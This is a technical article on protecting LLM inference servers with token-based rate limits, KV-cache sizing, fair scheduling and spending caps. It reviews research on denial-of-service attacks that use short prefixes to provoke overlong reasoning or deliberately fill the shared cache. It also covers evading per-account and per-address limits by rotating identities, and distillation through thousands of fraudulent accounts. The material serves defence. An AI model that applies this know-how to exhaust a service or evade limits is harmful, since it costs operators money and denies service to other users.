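A fully patched server still has to process every valid request, however much compute it needs. Limits stop one caller from using up the GPU capacity or the budget, but only if they measure how much compute and money each request uses.

### Why counting requests is not enough

Suppose a model receives two requests. The first has a prompt of 1,000 tokens and gets an answer of 200. The second has a prompt of 24,000 tokens and gets an answer of 8,000. A request limit counts each as one request, but a token limit counts 1,200 tokens for the first and 32,000 for the second, about 27 times as many.

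Even the token count understates the difference between the two requests, because a request occupies the KV cache for as long as it runs. The short request holds an average of 1,100 tokens in the cache for 4 seconds, or 4,400 token-seconds. The long one holds an average of 28,000 tokens for 160 seconds, or about 4.5 million token-seconds, roughly a thousand times as much.

Under a cap of ten requests a minute, a caller who sent only long requests would soon need room for 27 of them at once, or about 750,000 tokens. This is far more than the 80 GB GPU in the first example could hold. *Chatter Attack* (2026) describes an attack that gets around such a cap by sending resource-intensive requests no more often than ordinary ones.

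OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* covers applications that let users run a model without effective limits. It lists consequences including outages, large bills and copies of the model made from its answers. Its 15 countermeasures include checks on input size, user quotas, timeouts, and caps on queued and total actions. Its advice on rate limiting mentions only the number of requests, so an operator who followed that item alone would treat the two requests above as equal. OWASP doesn't rank the measures or report how well any of them works.

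### The token bucket

Anthropic's *Rate limits* names the token bucket as the method behind the company's own limits, and many gateways use it too. The "tokens" in the name are permits, not pieces of text. A caller's bucket holds at most b permits and gains r permits a second until it is full. Each request removes as many permits as it costs, and if too few are left, the gateway refuses the request or makes it wait. In any period of t seconds, the caller can therefore use at most

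b + rt permits

With a bucket size of b = 60 requests and a refill rate of r = 1 per second, a caller can send 60 requests at once and then one per second. That allows up to 120 in the first minute, twice the nominal rate, so an operator who wants a stricter limit needs a smaller bucket. Anthropic warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second.

A simpler method counts requests and resets the count at the start of each minute. A caller can then send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 just after it, for a total of 120 within two seconds. The token bucket would allow at most 62 in that time.

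Limits on text tokens are harder to enforce because nobody knows the length of an answer in advance. The gateway can reserve enough for the longest answer the request allows, then return what the model doesn't use. Suppose a bucket holds 60,000 permits, one per text token, and gains 100 a second. A caller sends six requests at once, each with a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a maximum answer of 8,000. The gateway removes 10,000 permits for each request, which empties the bucket, so it would refuse a seventh. Ten seconds later, the model has finished all six answers, each 500 tokens long. The gateway returns 6 × 7,500 = 45,000 permits, and the bucket has gained another 1,000, so it now holds 46,000.

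If the gateway had charged only for the prompts at first, the caller could have started 30 requests, which together could have generated 240,000 tokens, four times the size of the bucket. However, when the gateway reserves tokens, it can refuse requests that would have fitted, so applications should set a realistic maximum. With a maximum of 1,000 tokens, the bucket would have had room for 20 requests instead of six.

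Amazon's Bedrock reserves capacity in this way. In an example from AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*, Bedrock first deducts 36,000 tokens from the customer's quota for a request that finally counts as 9,000. If the application sets no maximum, Bedrock uses the model's own maximum. AWS re:Post's *TPM RPM quota monitoring dashboard for Amazon Bedrock* gives the example of a 100-token answer for which Bedrock reserved 65,000 tokens.

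Bedrock can also reserve too little quota. Each output token of some models counts as 5, 10 or 15 tokens towards the quota, but the initial deduction ignores this weighting. In AWS's second example, Bedrock initially deducts 5,250 tokens, but the final count is again 9,000. AWS describes the initial deduction as slightly higher than the final count, which contradicts these figures. With a quota of 200,000 tokens, Bedrock could admit 38 such requests at once, and they would finally count as 342,000 tokens.

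Anthropic counts output tokens as the model generates them, regardless of the maximum answer length. A large provider has enough spare capacity to absorb some overshoot, but an operator with one or two GPU servers does not, so reserving tokens for the maximum answer in advance is safer there. *Token Management in Multi-Tenant AI Inference Platforms* (2026) describes a gateway for shared models that does this by admitting a request only if the prompt and the maximum answer fit within the customer's remaining allocation.

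### What to limit and where

| Limit | Where it applies | What it restrains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | Gateway | Floods of small requests, key guessing | A few very expensive requests |
| Input tokens per minute | Gateway | Long prompts | Long answers |
| Output tokens per minute | Gateway | Long answers | Long prompts |
| Simultaneous requests | Gateway (per caller), inference server (in total) | Slow requests that pile up | The size of each request |
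| Share of the KV cache | Gateway or the server's scheduler | One caller filling the GPU's memory | Steady use that adds up over a month |
| Tool calls per task | The program that runs the agent | Agents stuck in a loop | A single expensive call |
| Money per day or month | Gateway and the provider's account | Total loss | Short bursts that slow the service |

The limit on tool calls is easy to overlook. An agent usually sends the model the whole history again after each tool call, so the total number of input tokens grows much faster than the number of calls. If the history starts at 2,000 tokens and each call adds 1,000, a task with 20 tool calls sends the model 252,000 input tokens. A task with 100 calls sends 5.25 million, about 21 times as many.

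Providers' own limits depend mainly on tokens. In Anthropic's Start tier, the lowest of its standard tiers, an organisation may make 4,000 requests a minute to the Claude Fable 5 models and use 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute. At 4,000 requests a minute, each request could average only 125 input and 25 output tokens, so an organisation will normally reach a token limit first. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint* lists some models with no request limit.

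Anthropic doesn't count input read from a cache of earlier prompts toward its rate limit. If 80% of the input comes from the cache, a limit of 2 million tokens a minute allows 10 million in total. An operator who copies this rule should apply it only to the rate limit, because cached text saves computation but still takes up GPU memory.

OpenAI also restricts how fast traffic may grow. Its rule of thumb for traffic above a million input tokens a minute is an increase of at most 50% every 15 minutes, so a customer would need about an hour and a half to go from one million to ten million. A rule like this slows down a thief with a stolen key even when the key's normal limits are high, but it also delays a customer who launches a popular product.

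### Refusals and retries

A gateway normally refuses excess requests with the error code 429 before they reach the model. An inference server is more likely to queue them, so users wait longer for the first token instead of getting an error. The queue needs a maximum length and a timeout, or the server will spend time generating answers for users who have already given up.

Overload can also create extra work. vLLM's *Optimization and Tuning* explains that when the KV cache is full, the server can interrupt running requests, free their memory and recompute them later. Cutting off an answer partway wastes work too. AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint* describes an interface that stops generating when the customer's output quota runs out. The response includes the reason for stopping, but an application that doesn't check it may treat a partial answer as complete.

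Programs usually retry when their requests are refused, and many retrying at once can keep a service overloaded. The problem gets worse when several layers retry independently. If an application makes six attempts, its software library makes three for each attempt, and the gateway makes three for each library request, one question from a user can become 54 requests. OpenAI advises customers to turn off retries in the library or count them towards the application's total. OpenAI also counts failed requests towards the rate limit, so a program that keeps resending may never get through.

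AWS recommends waiting one second before retrying after the first failure, doubling the wait each time, and stopping after six attempts. The five waits add up to 31 seconds. Each wait also needs to include a random amount of time. If a server refuses 1,000 clients at the same moment and they all wait exactly one second, it will receive all 1,000 requests together again. If they spread their retries over ten seconds, it will receive about 100 a second.

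Retrying is useless when a provider refuses a request because the customer has reached a spending cap. Anthropic uses code 429 for its own monthly cap as well, but the response doesn't include a retry time, and access returns only the next month or after the cap is raised. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* lists separate error codes for usage limits, spending limits and exhausted credit. The gateway should read these codes, stop retrying and alert an administrator. It should not switch automatically to another provider, as many gateways do after an error, because the spending would continue there.

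### Sizing a limit from GPU memory

An operator can work out how many requests a GPU can hold from the model's published configuration. For Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, Qwen lists 36 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head size of 128 and two-byte numbers. Each token in the KV cache therefore takes

2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes

or about 147 kB. The configuration also lists 32 attention heads, and using that number by mistake would make the result four times too large. Some models keep only the most recent tokens in certain layers, which saves memory, but this one keeps them all.

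By default, vLLM uses 90% of a GPU's memory for the weights, working space and cache, according to Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*. On a 48 GB GPU, that is 43.2 GB. The model has about 8.2 billion parameters of two bytes each, so the weights take 16.4 GB. If the working space takes 0.8 GB, 26 GB remains for the cache, enough for about 176,000 tokens. That is room for 44 requests of 4,000 tokens or five of 32,000. vLLM would start a sixth 32,000-token request if its prompt fitted, but it would have to interrupt a request once the growing answers filled the cache.

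The working space is the least certain number in this sum. The owner of a 24 GB GPU reported on vLLM's user forum that raising the number of tokens processed in one step from 64K to 80K cut the memory left for the cache by 27%, from 6.24 to 4.53 GiB. vLLM reports the available cache when it starts, so the operator should check the estimate against that figure.

The safest request limit is one at which every request can reach its maximum length and still fit in the cache. On this GPU, 22 requests of up to 8,000 tokens need at most 176,000 tokens of cache, so it can't run out. But if most requests use only 2,000 tokens, about three quarters of the cache stays empty while other users wait. Allowing more requests uses the GPU better but risks occasional interruptions. If interruptions become frequent, vLLM suggests lowering the limit again.

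These settings apply to the whole server, so one caller could still take all 22 places. The gateway can prevent this by capping the total tokens in each caller's running requests, counting both the prompt and the maximum answer. With a cap of 44,000 tokens, a quarter of the cache, a caller can run 11 requests of 4,000 tokens or one of 32,000.

### Sharing a busy server fairly

A fixed limit refuses callers who exceed it even when the GPU is idle. Fair scheduling avoids this by deciding whose request runs next, so heavy users wait only when others need the server. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a fair scheduling method called the Virtual Token Counter.

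The server keeps a counter for each caller. In the experiments, each input token adds one unit and each output token adds two, because output takes more work. When the server has room for another request, it picks the waiting caller with the lowest counter and runs that caller's oldest request. It adds the prompt's tokens to the counter immediately and each output token as it is generated, so it doesn't have to predict the answer's length.

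A caller who has been away could return with a very low counter and occupy the server for a long time. To prevent this, the server raises a returning caller's counter to the lowest value among the callers already waiting. If two callers are waiting with counters of 50,000 and 12,000, and a third returns with 3,000, the third starts at 12,000.

Sheng and colleagues proved a limit on how unequal the service can become. If two callers both have requests waiting throughout a period, the difference between the amounts of service they receive is at most

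2 × max(wₚ × L, w_q × M)

Here wₚ and w_q are the weights of input and output tokens, L is the longest allowed prompt, and M is the number of tokens that fit in the running batch. For the Qwen server above, M is 176,000 and the limit is 704,000 units, equivalent to 352,000 output tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, the server would take almost six minutes to generate that many. The limit doesn't grow with time, so the difference is negligible over a day but can be large over a few minutes. Sheng and colleagues proved that no scheduler can guarantee a limit below half of this one unless it interrupts running requests or leaves memory unused.

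A caller with no requests waiting or running is also guaranteed that the next request will start within 2(n − 1) × max(wₚ × L, w_q × M) / a seconds, where n is the number of callers and a is the server's lowest speed in units per second. With ten callers and a speed of 2,000 units per second, the worst case is 53 minutes, which is too long to promise callers. Performance was much better in the experiments, where a caller who sent 30 requests a minute had roughly constant response times while another caller's traffic grew past half of the server's capacity.

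The researchers also replayed ten minutes of traffic based on the Chatbot Arena website, with 27 callers and 210 requests a minute. The service difference in the table measures how unequal the callers' shares were, after allowing for callers who asked for less.

| Method | Tokens per second | Average service difference |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 777 | 434 |
| 5 requests a minute per caller | 340 | 84 |
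| 30 requests a minute per caller | 747 | 309 |
| Virtual Token Counter | 779 | 252 |

The strict request limit was the fairest by this measure, but only by refusing so many requests that the server did less than half as much work. The Virtual Token Counter kept the server fully busy and slowed only the callers who asked for more than their share. Their waiting times rose sharply, so the queue still needs a maximum length. The 27 "callers" were models on the website, each with the traffic of many people, and none of that traffic was meant to defeat the scheduler.

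*Equinox* (2025) argues that equal token counts don't guarantee fairness, because many short requests and a few long ones can have the same token total and still get unequal treatment. It uses two counters, one for the service users experience and one for the resources they consume.

A gateway that forwards requests to an outside provider can divide its allowance among applications, even though it can't control the provider's scheduler. *Dispatch Control for Priority-Based, Multi-Tenant Workflows under Multi-Resource External Rate Limits* (2026) proposes holding requests back before they reach the provider, so that no application uses up the request or token limit and leaves none for the others.

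Fair scheduling does not limit total use. A caller alone on the server at night gets all of its capacity. This costs little on the operator's own GPUs, but on a rented model every token adds to the bill.

### Whom to count

Fair scheduling and fixed limits both depend on what counts as one caller. If an employee and an attacker compete for a server, fair scheduling gives each of them half, but if the attacker opens nine accounts and each account counts as a caller, the attacker gets 90%.

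| Count by | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Contains one stolen key or faulty program | Users who can create keys can multiply their allowance |
| User account | Covers all of a person's keys | False accounts, where signing up is easy |
| Internet address | Works before login | An office may share one address, and an attacker may have thousands |
| Organisation or project | Matches the bill | One user can use up everyone's share |
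| Payment method | Links accounts that look unrelated | Free users have none, and thieves use stolen cards |

Operators should combine several limits and enforce whichever one a caller reaches first. The gateway should identify callers by their login or key, never by a request field they can change. For IPv6, it should apply limits to whole address blocks, because a single home connection often has 2⁶⁴ addresses.

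The large providers limit usage by customer. Google applies Gemini API limits to each project, so creating extra keys doesn't raise them. Anthropic applies limits to each organisation and lets customers set lower ones for each workspace, a subdivision of the account. OpenAI applies limits to each organisation and project but not to each user. If a company's gateway sends all employees' questions through one OpenAI project, a single employee can use up the whole allowance. OpenAI advises customers to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their users.

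Per-account limits fail against someone who can open thousands of accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 per account, which the current Start tier would allow in ten seconds. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

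Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times. Anthropic also used IP addresses, request metadata and information from other companies.

The company has not published the underlying data, so outsiders can't check its claims about who was responsible, and it uses the case to argue for limits on chip exports. Its total also leaves out any accounts it failed to detect. The lesson for rate limits doesn't depend on who ran the accounts, and it is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding of software that rotates accounts to collect free access.

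Operators can make extra accounts less useful by setting very low limits on new ones. Anthropic starts some new customers below its standard limits. Google moves a customer from its first paid tier to its second only after $100 of spending and three days. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock* lists payment history and fraudulent use among the reasons for changing an account's default quotas.

Even with a low starting limit, an attacker who opens 1,000 accounts with $5 of free use each can cost the operator $5,000. A joint limit for all new accounts solves this. If accounts less than a week old share 10% of the server's capacity, an attacker can't get more than that, however many accounts they open. Genuine new users may have to wait during an attack, but established users keep the other 90%.

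### Billing alerts and hard caps

A denial-of-wallet attack can become expensive within hours. At ten cents a call, the roughly 24,000 successful calls an hour in Wiz's case would cost the victim $2,400 an hour.

Many budget settings only send a warning. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes alerts, after which traffic continues, from hard limits, after which requests fail. To set a hard limit, the customer has to turn on enforcement as well as enter a monthly amount. Older advice can be misleading. For example, a post in *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project* describes OpenAI's earlier monthly budget, which never stopped requests.

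Hard caps take effect late because providers need time to add up costs. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, put the delay for Google's project caps at about ten minutes and say that customers pay for what they use in that time. In the example above, those ten minutes of usage would cost $400. Customers should therefore set the cap somewhat below what they can afford.

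Google also limits how fast customers can spend, which reduces the overshoot. Where this limit applies, customers in the first paid tier can spend at most $10 in any ten minutes, and those in higher tiers $200. A thief would therefore need more than four hours to reach the first tier's monthly cap of $250, which leaves time for someone to respond to an alert.

Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes another type of cap, which applies to one service in one project. The cap triggers emails at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, then blocks new requests but lets running ones finish. If an administrator lifts the cap to restore the service without also raising the budget amount, it won't trigger again that month, even if an attack is still running up charges.

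A hard cap also gives an attacker a way to stop the service. If a company has a single monthly cap of $3,000 and an attacker uses it up on the first day, the model may be unavailable for the rest of the month. An additional daily cap of $150 at the gateway would limit that day's loss to $150, and the outage would end at midnight. Separate caps for the public service and internal users keep an attack on one from stopping the other.

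Operators who run models on rented GPUs also need to cap the number of GPUs they rent. OWASP recommends adding machines automatically as demand rises, but without a cap, a flood of requests increases the bill instead of slowing the service. If a GPU costs $4 an hour, a cap of 20 limits the cost to $80 an hour. Once all 20 are busy, the gateway has to queue or refuse further requests.

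## How well limits withstand denial-of-service attacks

An attacker who stays within a rate limit can still fill a server if each request runs for a long time. Little's law, a basic result about queues, gives the average number of requests that run at once:

running requests = arrivals per second × average duration in seconds

If two requests arrive per second and each lasts five seconds, ten run at once. If a tenth of them last 100 seconds instead, the average duration rises to 14.5 seconds and 29 run at once, although requests arrive no faster. Stopping the long ones after 20 seconds brings the number down to 13.

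The effect on the KV cache is even greater, because longer answers also take up more space. At 50 tokens a second, excluding prompts, the answers in this example occupy an average of 1,250 cached tokens in normal operation. The long requests raise that to about 51,000, and the 20-second cap lowers it to about 3,100. The memory that long answers occupy grows with the square of their duration, so halving an output cap cuts that memory to a quarter.

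Little's law holds only while the server keeps up with demand. If work arrives faster than the server can finish it, the queue keeps growing.

### Ordinary limits against long answers

The attack in *Chatter Attack* targets reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A short string in front of the question makes the model write doubts about its own reasoning and keep going. To test defences, the researchers ran a small reasoning model in vLLM on one GPU and sent it a request every two to four seconds for 50 minutes. One request in ten was an attack. The attacker had 20 accounts at five IP addresses, so each account sent about one request every ten minutes.

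| Defence | Setting | Running requests | Time to first token (ms) | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 2.2 | 22.4 | 78.8 |
| Attack, no defence | | 17.4 | 40.1 | 60.3 |
| Per-user rate limit | 20 requests and 10,000 tokens a minute | 16.4 | 42.9 | 56.0 |
| Output cap | 8,192 tokens | 6.2 | 30.0 | 71.3 |
| Spending cap, one account | About 100,000 output tokens per account | 13.2 | 33.3 | 64.5 |
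| Spending cap, rotating accounts | Same | 15.6 | 53.8 | 45.8 |
| Address blocking, one address | Ten minutes after three long outputs in a row | 7.4 | 36.8 | 60.1 |
| Address blocking, rotating addresses | Same | 19.3 | 43.8 | 52.9 |
| Loop detection | Ten-minute ban after three repetitive outputs | 9.1 | 39.6 | 58.6 |
| Monitoring for excessive reasoning | Ten-minute ban after three flagged outputs | 6.2 | 31.4 | 67.5 |
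| Early termination | Stops long or self-doubting answers while they run | 26.0 | 68.0 | 44.2 |

The per-user limit of 10,000 tokens a minute had almost no effect because the attack stayed well below it. At 60 tokens a second, one running answer produces 3,600 tokens a minute. A gateway that counts the maximum answer length against the limit in advance would have refused any request for 16,384 tokens, the maximum in the paper's general settings, including requests from legitimate users.

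The result for the output cap is the most convincing because it is close to what Little's law predicts. At 71.3 tokens a second, an answer of 8,192 tokens takes 115 seconds. Two such attacks a minute keep an average of 3.8 requests running, and ordinary traffic adds about 2.2, so the predicted average is 6.0. The measured average was 6.2.

The same calculation for answers of 16,384 tokens gives about 12 running requests without a defence, not 17.4. The undefended server may have allowed longer answers than the general settings suggest. If so, part of the cap's apparent benefit comes from comparing it with a server that allowed unusually long answers.

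Two other results are hard to explain. Loop detection triggered only ten times and led to three account bans. Those bans covered 30 of the attacker's 1,000 account-minutes, or 3%, yet the number of running requests fell by nearly half. The spending cap should have stopped an attacker with one account after seven to ten answers, about five minutes into the test, but the average stayed at 13.2.

Early termination even appeared to worsen the attack's impact. *Chatter Attack* attributes this to later attack requests taking up the freed capacity. But the test sent attack requests at a fixed rate, so shorter answers should have left fewer of them running at once. The paper gives no error margins for these averages, and differences between runs may be larger than some of the effects. For example, the rise from 17.4 to 19.3 with rotating addresses is not good evidence that blocking addresses does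 harm.

Rotating addresses may still defeat the block, since each new address gets three long answers before the rule applies. An attacker could also avoid the block by sending a short request after every second long one, because the rule counts only consecutive long outputs. Counting an account's long outputs over an hour would prevent this.

Monitoring for excessive reasoning can miss attacks that resemble legitimate work on a hard problem. A second language model that checked each finished answer missed up to 65.6% of the attacks for this reason. The check also ran only after the server had used 10,000 to 15,000 tokens on the answer.

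In the test reported in *Chatter Attack*, the undefended attack did little harm to other users. They waited 18 milliseconds longer for the first token, which nobody would notice, and their answers came about a quarter more slowly. The KV cache was only 17.3% full on average, so the server had plenty of room. The output cap recovered more than half of the lost speed, but the paper correctly concludes that no defence fully eliminates the attack.

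The attack's effect also depends heavily on the model. On simple maths questions, it lengthened the small model's answers from 424 tokens to 13,346, or 31.5 times the normal length. Instructing the model to be brief reduced this to 5,088 tokens, still 12 times the normal length. Attack strings prepared on another model only about doubled the length of answers from OpenAI's o3, from 363 tokens to 798. Strings prepared for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, made its answers 12 times as long on the same kind of question, but only about three times as long on harder tasks, where normal answers are already long.

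### How continuous batching protects other users

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that long answers alone barely delay other users, because modern inference servers use continuous batching. Older servers ran requests in fixed batches and started the next batch only when the longest answer was complete. At 50 tokens a second per answer, if 15 answers of 100 tokens shared a batch with one of 8,000, the next users waited 160 seconds. With continuous batching, the server can change the batch after every token, so waiting requests take the places of the 15 short answers as soon as those finish, after two seconds.

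Wang and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on a 48 GB GPU, the same model and GPU as in the earlier memory calculation. Even when 50 to 75% of requests were attacks, other users' time to first token rose by only 3 to 5.7%. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer. This per-token delay remains because the GPU has to read the cached text of all running requests at every step, so one user's long text delays everyone's next token.

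The researchers also derived an upper limit on the delay that one attack request can add. While the batch has free places and memory is available, this limit is the time the server needs to process the request's prompt, divided by the number of places in the batch. With 16 places and a prompt that takes 100 milliseconds to process, the limit is about 6 milliseconds, regardless of the answer's length.

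This protection ends when all 16 places are occupied, which by Little's law takes ten requests a minute lasting 100 seconds each. It also ends when the KV cache is full, which Wang and colleagues' own attack is designed to cause.

### Filling the shared cache

vLLM admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If the first one needs more cache space than is free, it waits, and so do all the requests behind it, even those small enough to fit. The attack uses long answers to create this blockage. It then sends shorter requests that push memory use just over the limit, so the server keeps interrupting running requests and recomputing their text later. The attacker can estimate how full the cache is from the delay between tokens in their own answers.

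The table gives the average time to first token for ordinary users, in seconds. ExtendAttack is an existing method of provoking long answers. The researchers first used it at fixed intervals, regardless of the cache's state.

| Model | No attack | ExtendAttack at fixed intervals | Filling the cache with plain-text prompts | Filling the cache with ExtendAttack prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 | 0.85 | 11.05 | 35.95 |
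| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 | 10.55 | 97.83 | 104.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 | 13.29 | 5.31 | 16.08 |

The delay was uneven across requests. On Qwen3-8B with plain-text prompts, the average was 11 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited about 400 seconds or more and accounted for at least four of those 11 seconds. An operator who watches only the typical delay could miss an attack that makes some users wait several minutes.

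Existing long-answer attacks can cause long delays, although Wang and colleagues call them largely ineffective. In their own table, ExtendAttack at fixed intervals delayed users by more than ten seconds on two of the three models. On the DeepSeek model, it did more harm than filling the cache with plain-text prompts. Long answers can fill the cache without careful timing if enough run at once, so the timing mainly makes the attack cheaper. Each run of the new attack cost between $0.42 and $0.95 at the prices the researchers assumed.

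They also tested SGLang, another inference server, which reserves space for up to 4,096 future output tokens when it admits a request. When it ran Gemma3-12B, three older attacks caused average waits of 175 to 267 seconds. A server that reserves memory from a pool shared by all callers can therefore run out of free space sooner. Reserving tokens at the gateway avoids this problem only if the tokens come out of each caller's own allowance.

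The researchers ran all the attacks on their own machines. The vLLM server used default settings, with no memory quotas for individual customers. An industry partner let the researchers observe the timing signal in a production system, but they did not attack that system.

### Why the two papers seem to disagree

*Chatter Attack* reports that long answers nearly doubled the time to first token, from 22 milliseconds to 40, while Wang and colleagues found an increase of a few per cent. The absolute increases are much closer. The first was 18 milliseconds, and the second was 5 to 9 milliseconds if that test had the 150-millisecond baseline in the table above.

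The two studies also used different baselines. *Chatter Attack* started with an almost idle server, so the number of running requests rose about eightfold when the attack began. Wang and colleagues kept the batch size at 16 and changed the share of attack requests in it. If their server was already busy with ordinary requests, replacing some of those with attacks would have added much less load.

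Neither of these tests filled the cache. *Chatter Attack* used only about a sixth of it, so users did not have to wait for memory. Delays of many seconds appeared only in the experiments where the cache ran out. Both papers are therefore consistent with long answers slowing everyone slightly while memory is free and blocking new requests once it is full. An operator should watch cache use and queue length, because the number of running requests alone doesn't show how close the cache is to full.

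### More GPUs and untested remedies

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of only one change to the service against their attack, which was adding GPUs. They kept the attack the same size and spread the model over more GPUs. Waiting times fell markedly between two GPUs and four, and the attack no longer worked with eight.

Memory capacity explains most of this. One such GPU has room for 22 requests of 8,000 tokens, as in the earlier calculation. Eight GPUs that share one copy of the model have room for about 2.2 million tokens, or 273 requests. That is about 12 times as many requests on eight times as many GPUs, because the weights take up space only once. But the test doesn't show what happens when the attacker also sends 12 times as many requests. The operator also has to pay for the extra GPUs all year, while the attacker pays only during an attack.

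Wang and colleagues propose several other remedies without testing them against the attack:

- A memory quota for each customer stops any one of them from filling the cache. But with the cap of 44,000 tokens from the earlier example, an attacker needs only four accounts. To withstand the 20 accounts in the *Chatter Attack* test, the quota would have to be below 8,800 tokens, which is barely enough for one long request. A joint quota for all new accounts would work better.
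- The server could skip a large waiting request and admit smaller ones behind it. This removes the blockage, but a steady flow of small requests could keep the large one waiting indefinitely, and attackers can send small requests too.
- Fair queues or priorities would also remove most of the blockage. They would not free the memory that running requests already occupy, so answers would still come more slowly.
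- The server could interrupt the request that uses the most memory instead of the newest one. This would often hit the attacker, but also anyone working with a long document.
- Sending the answer in larger pieces would hide the delay between tokens. The attacker could still fill the cache, only less efficiently, and all users would see their answers appear less smoothly.

The researchers also expect hard output caps to work and have some indirect evidence. When they attacked Llama 3.1 8B with a limit of 8,192 tokens for prompt and answer together, the time to first token was 127 milliseconds, compared with 144 without an attack. An operator could set the same limit. The researchers treat it as a property of the model, but it must have come from the test's configuration, because Llama 3.1 supports 131,072 tokens.

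The test does not isolate the effect of the limit, because the researchers didn't run the same model without it, and they say this model tends to end its answers early anyway. Other users' answers also slowed considerably, from 32 to 54 milliseconds per token, a 68% increase that the paper describes as minimal.

### A slow attack on a small server

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkTrap*, sent attack prompts at only ten requests a minute, which they describe as a typical commercial limit, though Anthropic's limits are now far higher. The target was an 8-billion-parameter model on four older consumer GPUs. Each prompt kept the server working for about four minutes, so by Little's law 40 requests would be running at once. The delay grew steadily until about the 40th prompt, when the first answers began to finish. But each new request also slowed the others, so the number running kept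 rising. After about 80 prompts, GPU memory ran out and many requests failed.

Li and colleagues conclude that output caps are not a practical defence. A cap of 1,024 tokens made almost no difference, and the service still slowed significantly with a cap of 256. Only a cap of 128 kept it stable, and few users would accept answers that short.

These results reflect the server's low capacity more than the effect of output caps. If every answer reaches the cap, ten requests a minute require 171 tokens a second with a cap of 1,024, 43 with a cap of 256 and 21 with a cap of 128. The server kept up only at the 128-token cap, so it could generate fewer than 43 tokens a second in total, less than the *Chatter Attack* server delivered to a single user while under attack. Ten legitimate requests a minute for 256-token answers would also have overloaded it. The test also used a general-purpose library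 instead of a dedicated inference server such as vLLM.

A limit can protect a server only if the server can handle the traffic the limit allows. To check this, an operator can calculate the worst-case load by multiplying the highest permitted request rate by the longest permitted answer. If 50 callers may each send ten requests a minute with answers of up to 1,024 tokens, the server may have to generate about 8,500 tokens a second.

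Li and colleagues tested two other defences on a larger machine with eight accelerators and a 70-billion-parameter model. The first stopped answers that contained too many repeated four-token sequences. It delayed the collapse by a few dozen prompts at most, because the model kept rephrasing the same ideas. It also slowed the service from the start, because it had to inspect every answer.

The second defence, a form of fair scheduling, let each request generate a fixed number of tokens, for example 1,024, before sending it to the back of the queue. This is stricter than the Virtual Token Counter in Sheng and colleagues' experiments, which lets a request finish once it has started. The defence kept the service running in a test with only one attacker, but Li and colleagues expect several attackers at once to congest the queue and delay ordinary users again.

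Finding effective prompts cost between $0.02 and $0.44 for the services whose costs the paper gives. Prompts made for one model mostly failed on unrelated models, but they often worked on models trained on the same set of examples. An attacker can prepare prompts for a popular open model on a private copy, without sending the operator any suspicious traffic beforehand.

### Screening prompts before they run

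Another approach is to reject attack prompts before they reach the model. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) uses three checks in sequence. The first compares the prompt's meaning with that of known attacks, the second searches the prompt for known attack strings, and the third uses a separate language model to judge whether it is an attack. If an attack still gets through, the system isolates the harmful part and adds it to its collection of known attacks.

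The researchers compared SHIELD with a perplexity filter, which flags improbable sequences of words, and with a filter based on a language model. The scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught and the share of alarms that were correct into one number from 0 to 100.

| Type of attack prompt | Perplexity filter | Language-model filter | SHIELD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningful text (AutoDoS) | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100.0 |
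| Meaningless strings (GCG-DoS) | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| Mixed (EOGen) | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| Meaningless strings (RL-GOAL) | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD scored best on three of the four attacks. The paper says it always does best, but the perplexity filter scored slightly higher on the mixed prompts. SHIELD's main advantage is on attacks in ordinary language, which a perplexity filter can't distinguish from normal requests. The plain-text prompts that Wang and colleagues used to fill the cache are of this type, but nobody has tested SHIELD against them.

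These scores probably overstate how well SHIELD would work in a real service. The harmless prompts came from five collections of test questions in maths, programming, science and general knowledge. An AutoDoS prompt asks for something like a report with a great many subtasks. It is easy to tell apart from a school maths problem, but would probably be harder to tell apart from a consultant's legitimate request for a long report with many parts.

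False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. If 100 of a million daily requests are attacks and the filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it refuses about 10,000 legitimate requests to stop at most 100 attacks. Sivaroopan and colleagues set the first check's threshold so that it flagged no harmless prompts in a 100-prompt validation set. Even if all 100 had been harmless, that result would be consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

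The checks also take time: 97 milliseconds for the first, 63 for the second and 1,600 for the third. The paper emphasises that attacks detected early skip the slow third check, but a legitimate prompt has to pass all three, which delays the first token by 1.76 seconds. That is about 100 times the delay that the undefended attack caused in the *Chatter Attack* test, though much less than the delays from a full cache. An operator could run the two quick checks all the time and turn on the third only when the cache is nearly full, or run the third while the model is generating and stop the answer if the check fails.

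### What the limits cost users with long requests

Each of these defences also affects people who need long answers, such as programmers, researchers and anyone working with long documents.

| Defence | Effect on a legitimate long request |
|---|---|
| Output cap | The answer stops before it is complete |
| Per-user token limit | The user has to wait after a long answer, or can't start one |
| Memory quota per customer | The user can run fewer long requests at once, or none above the quota |
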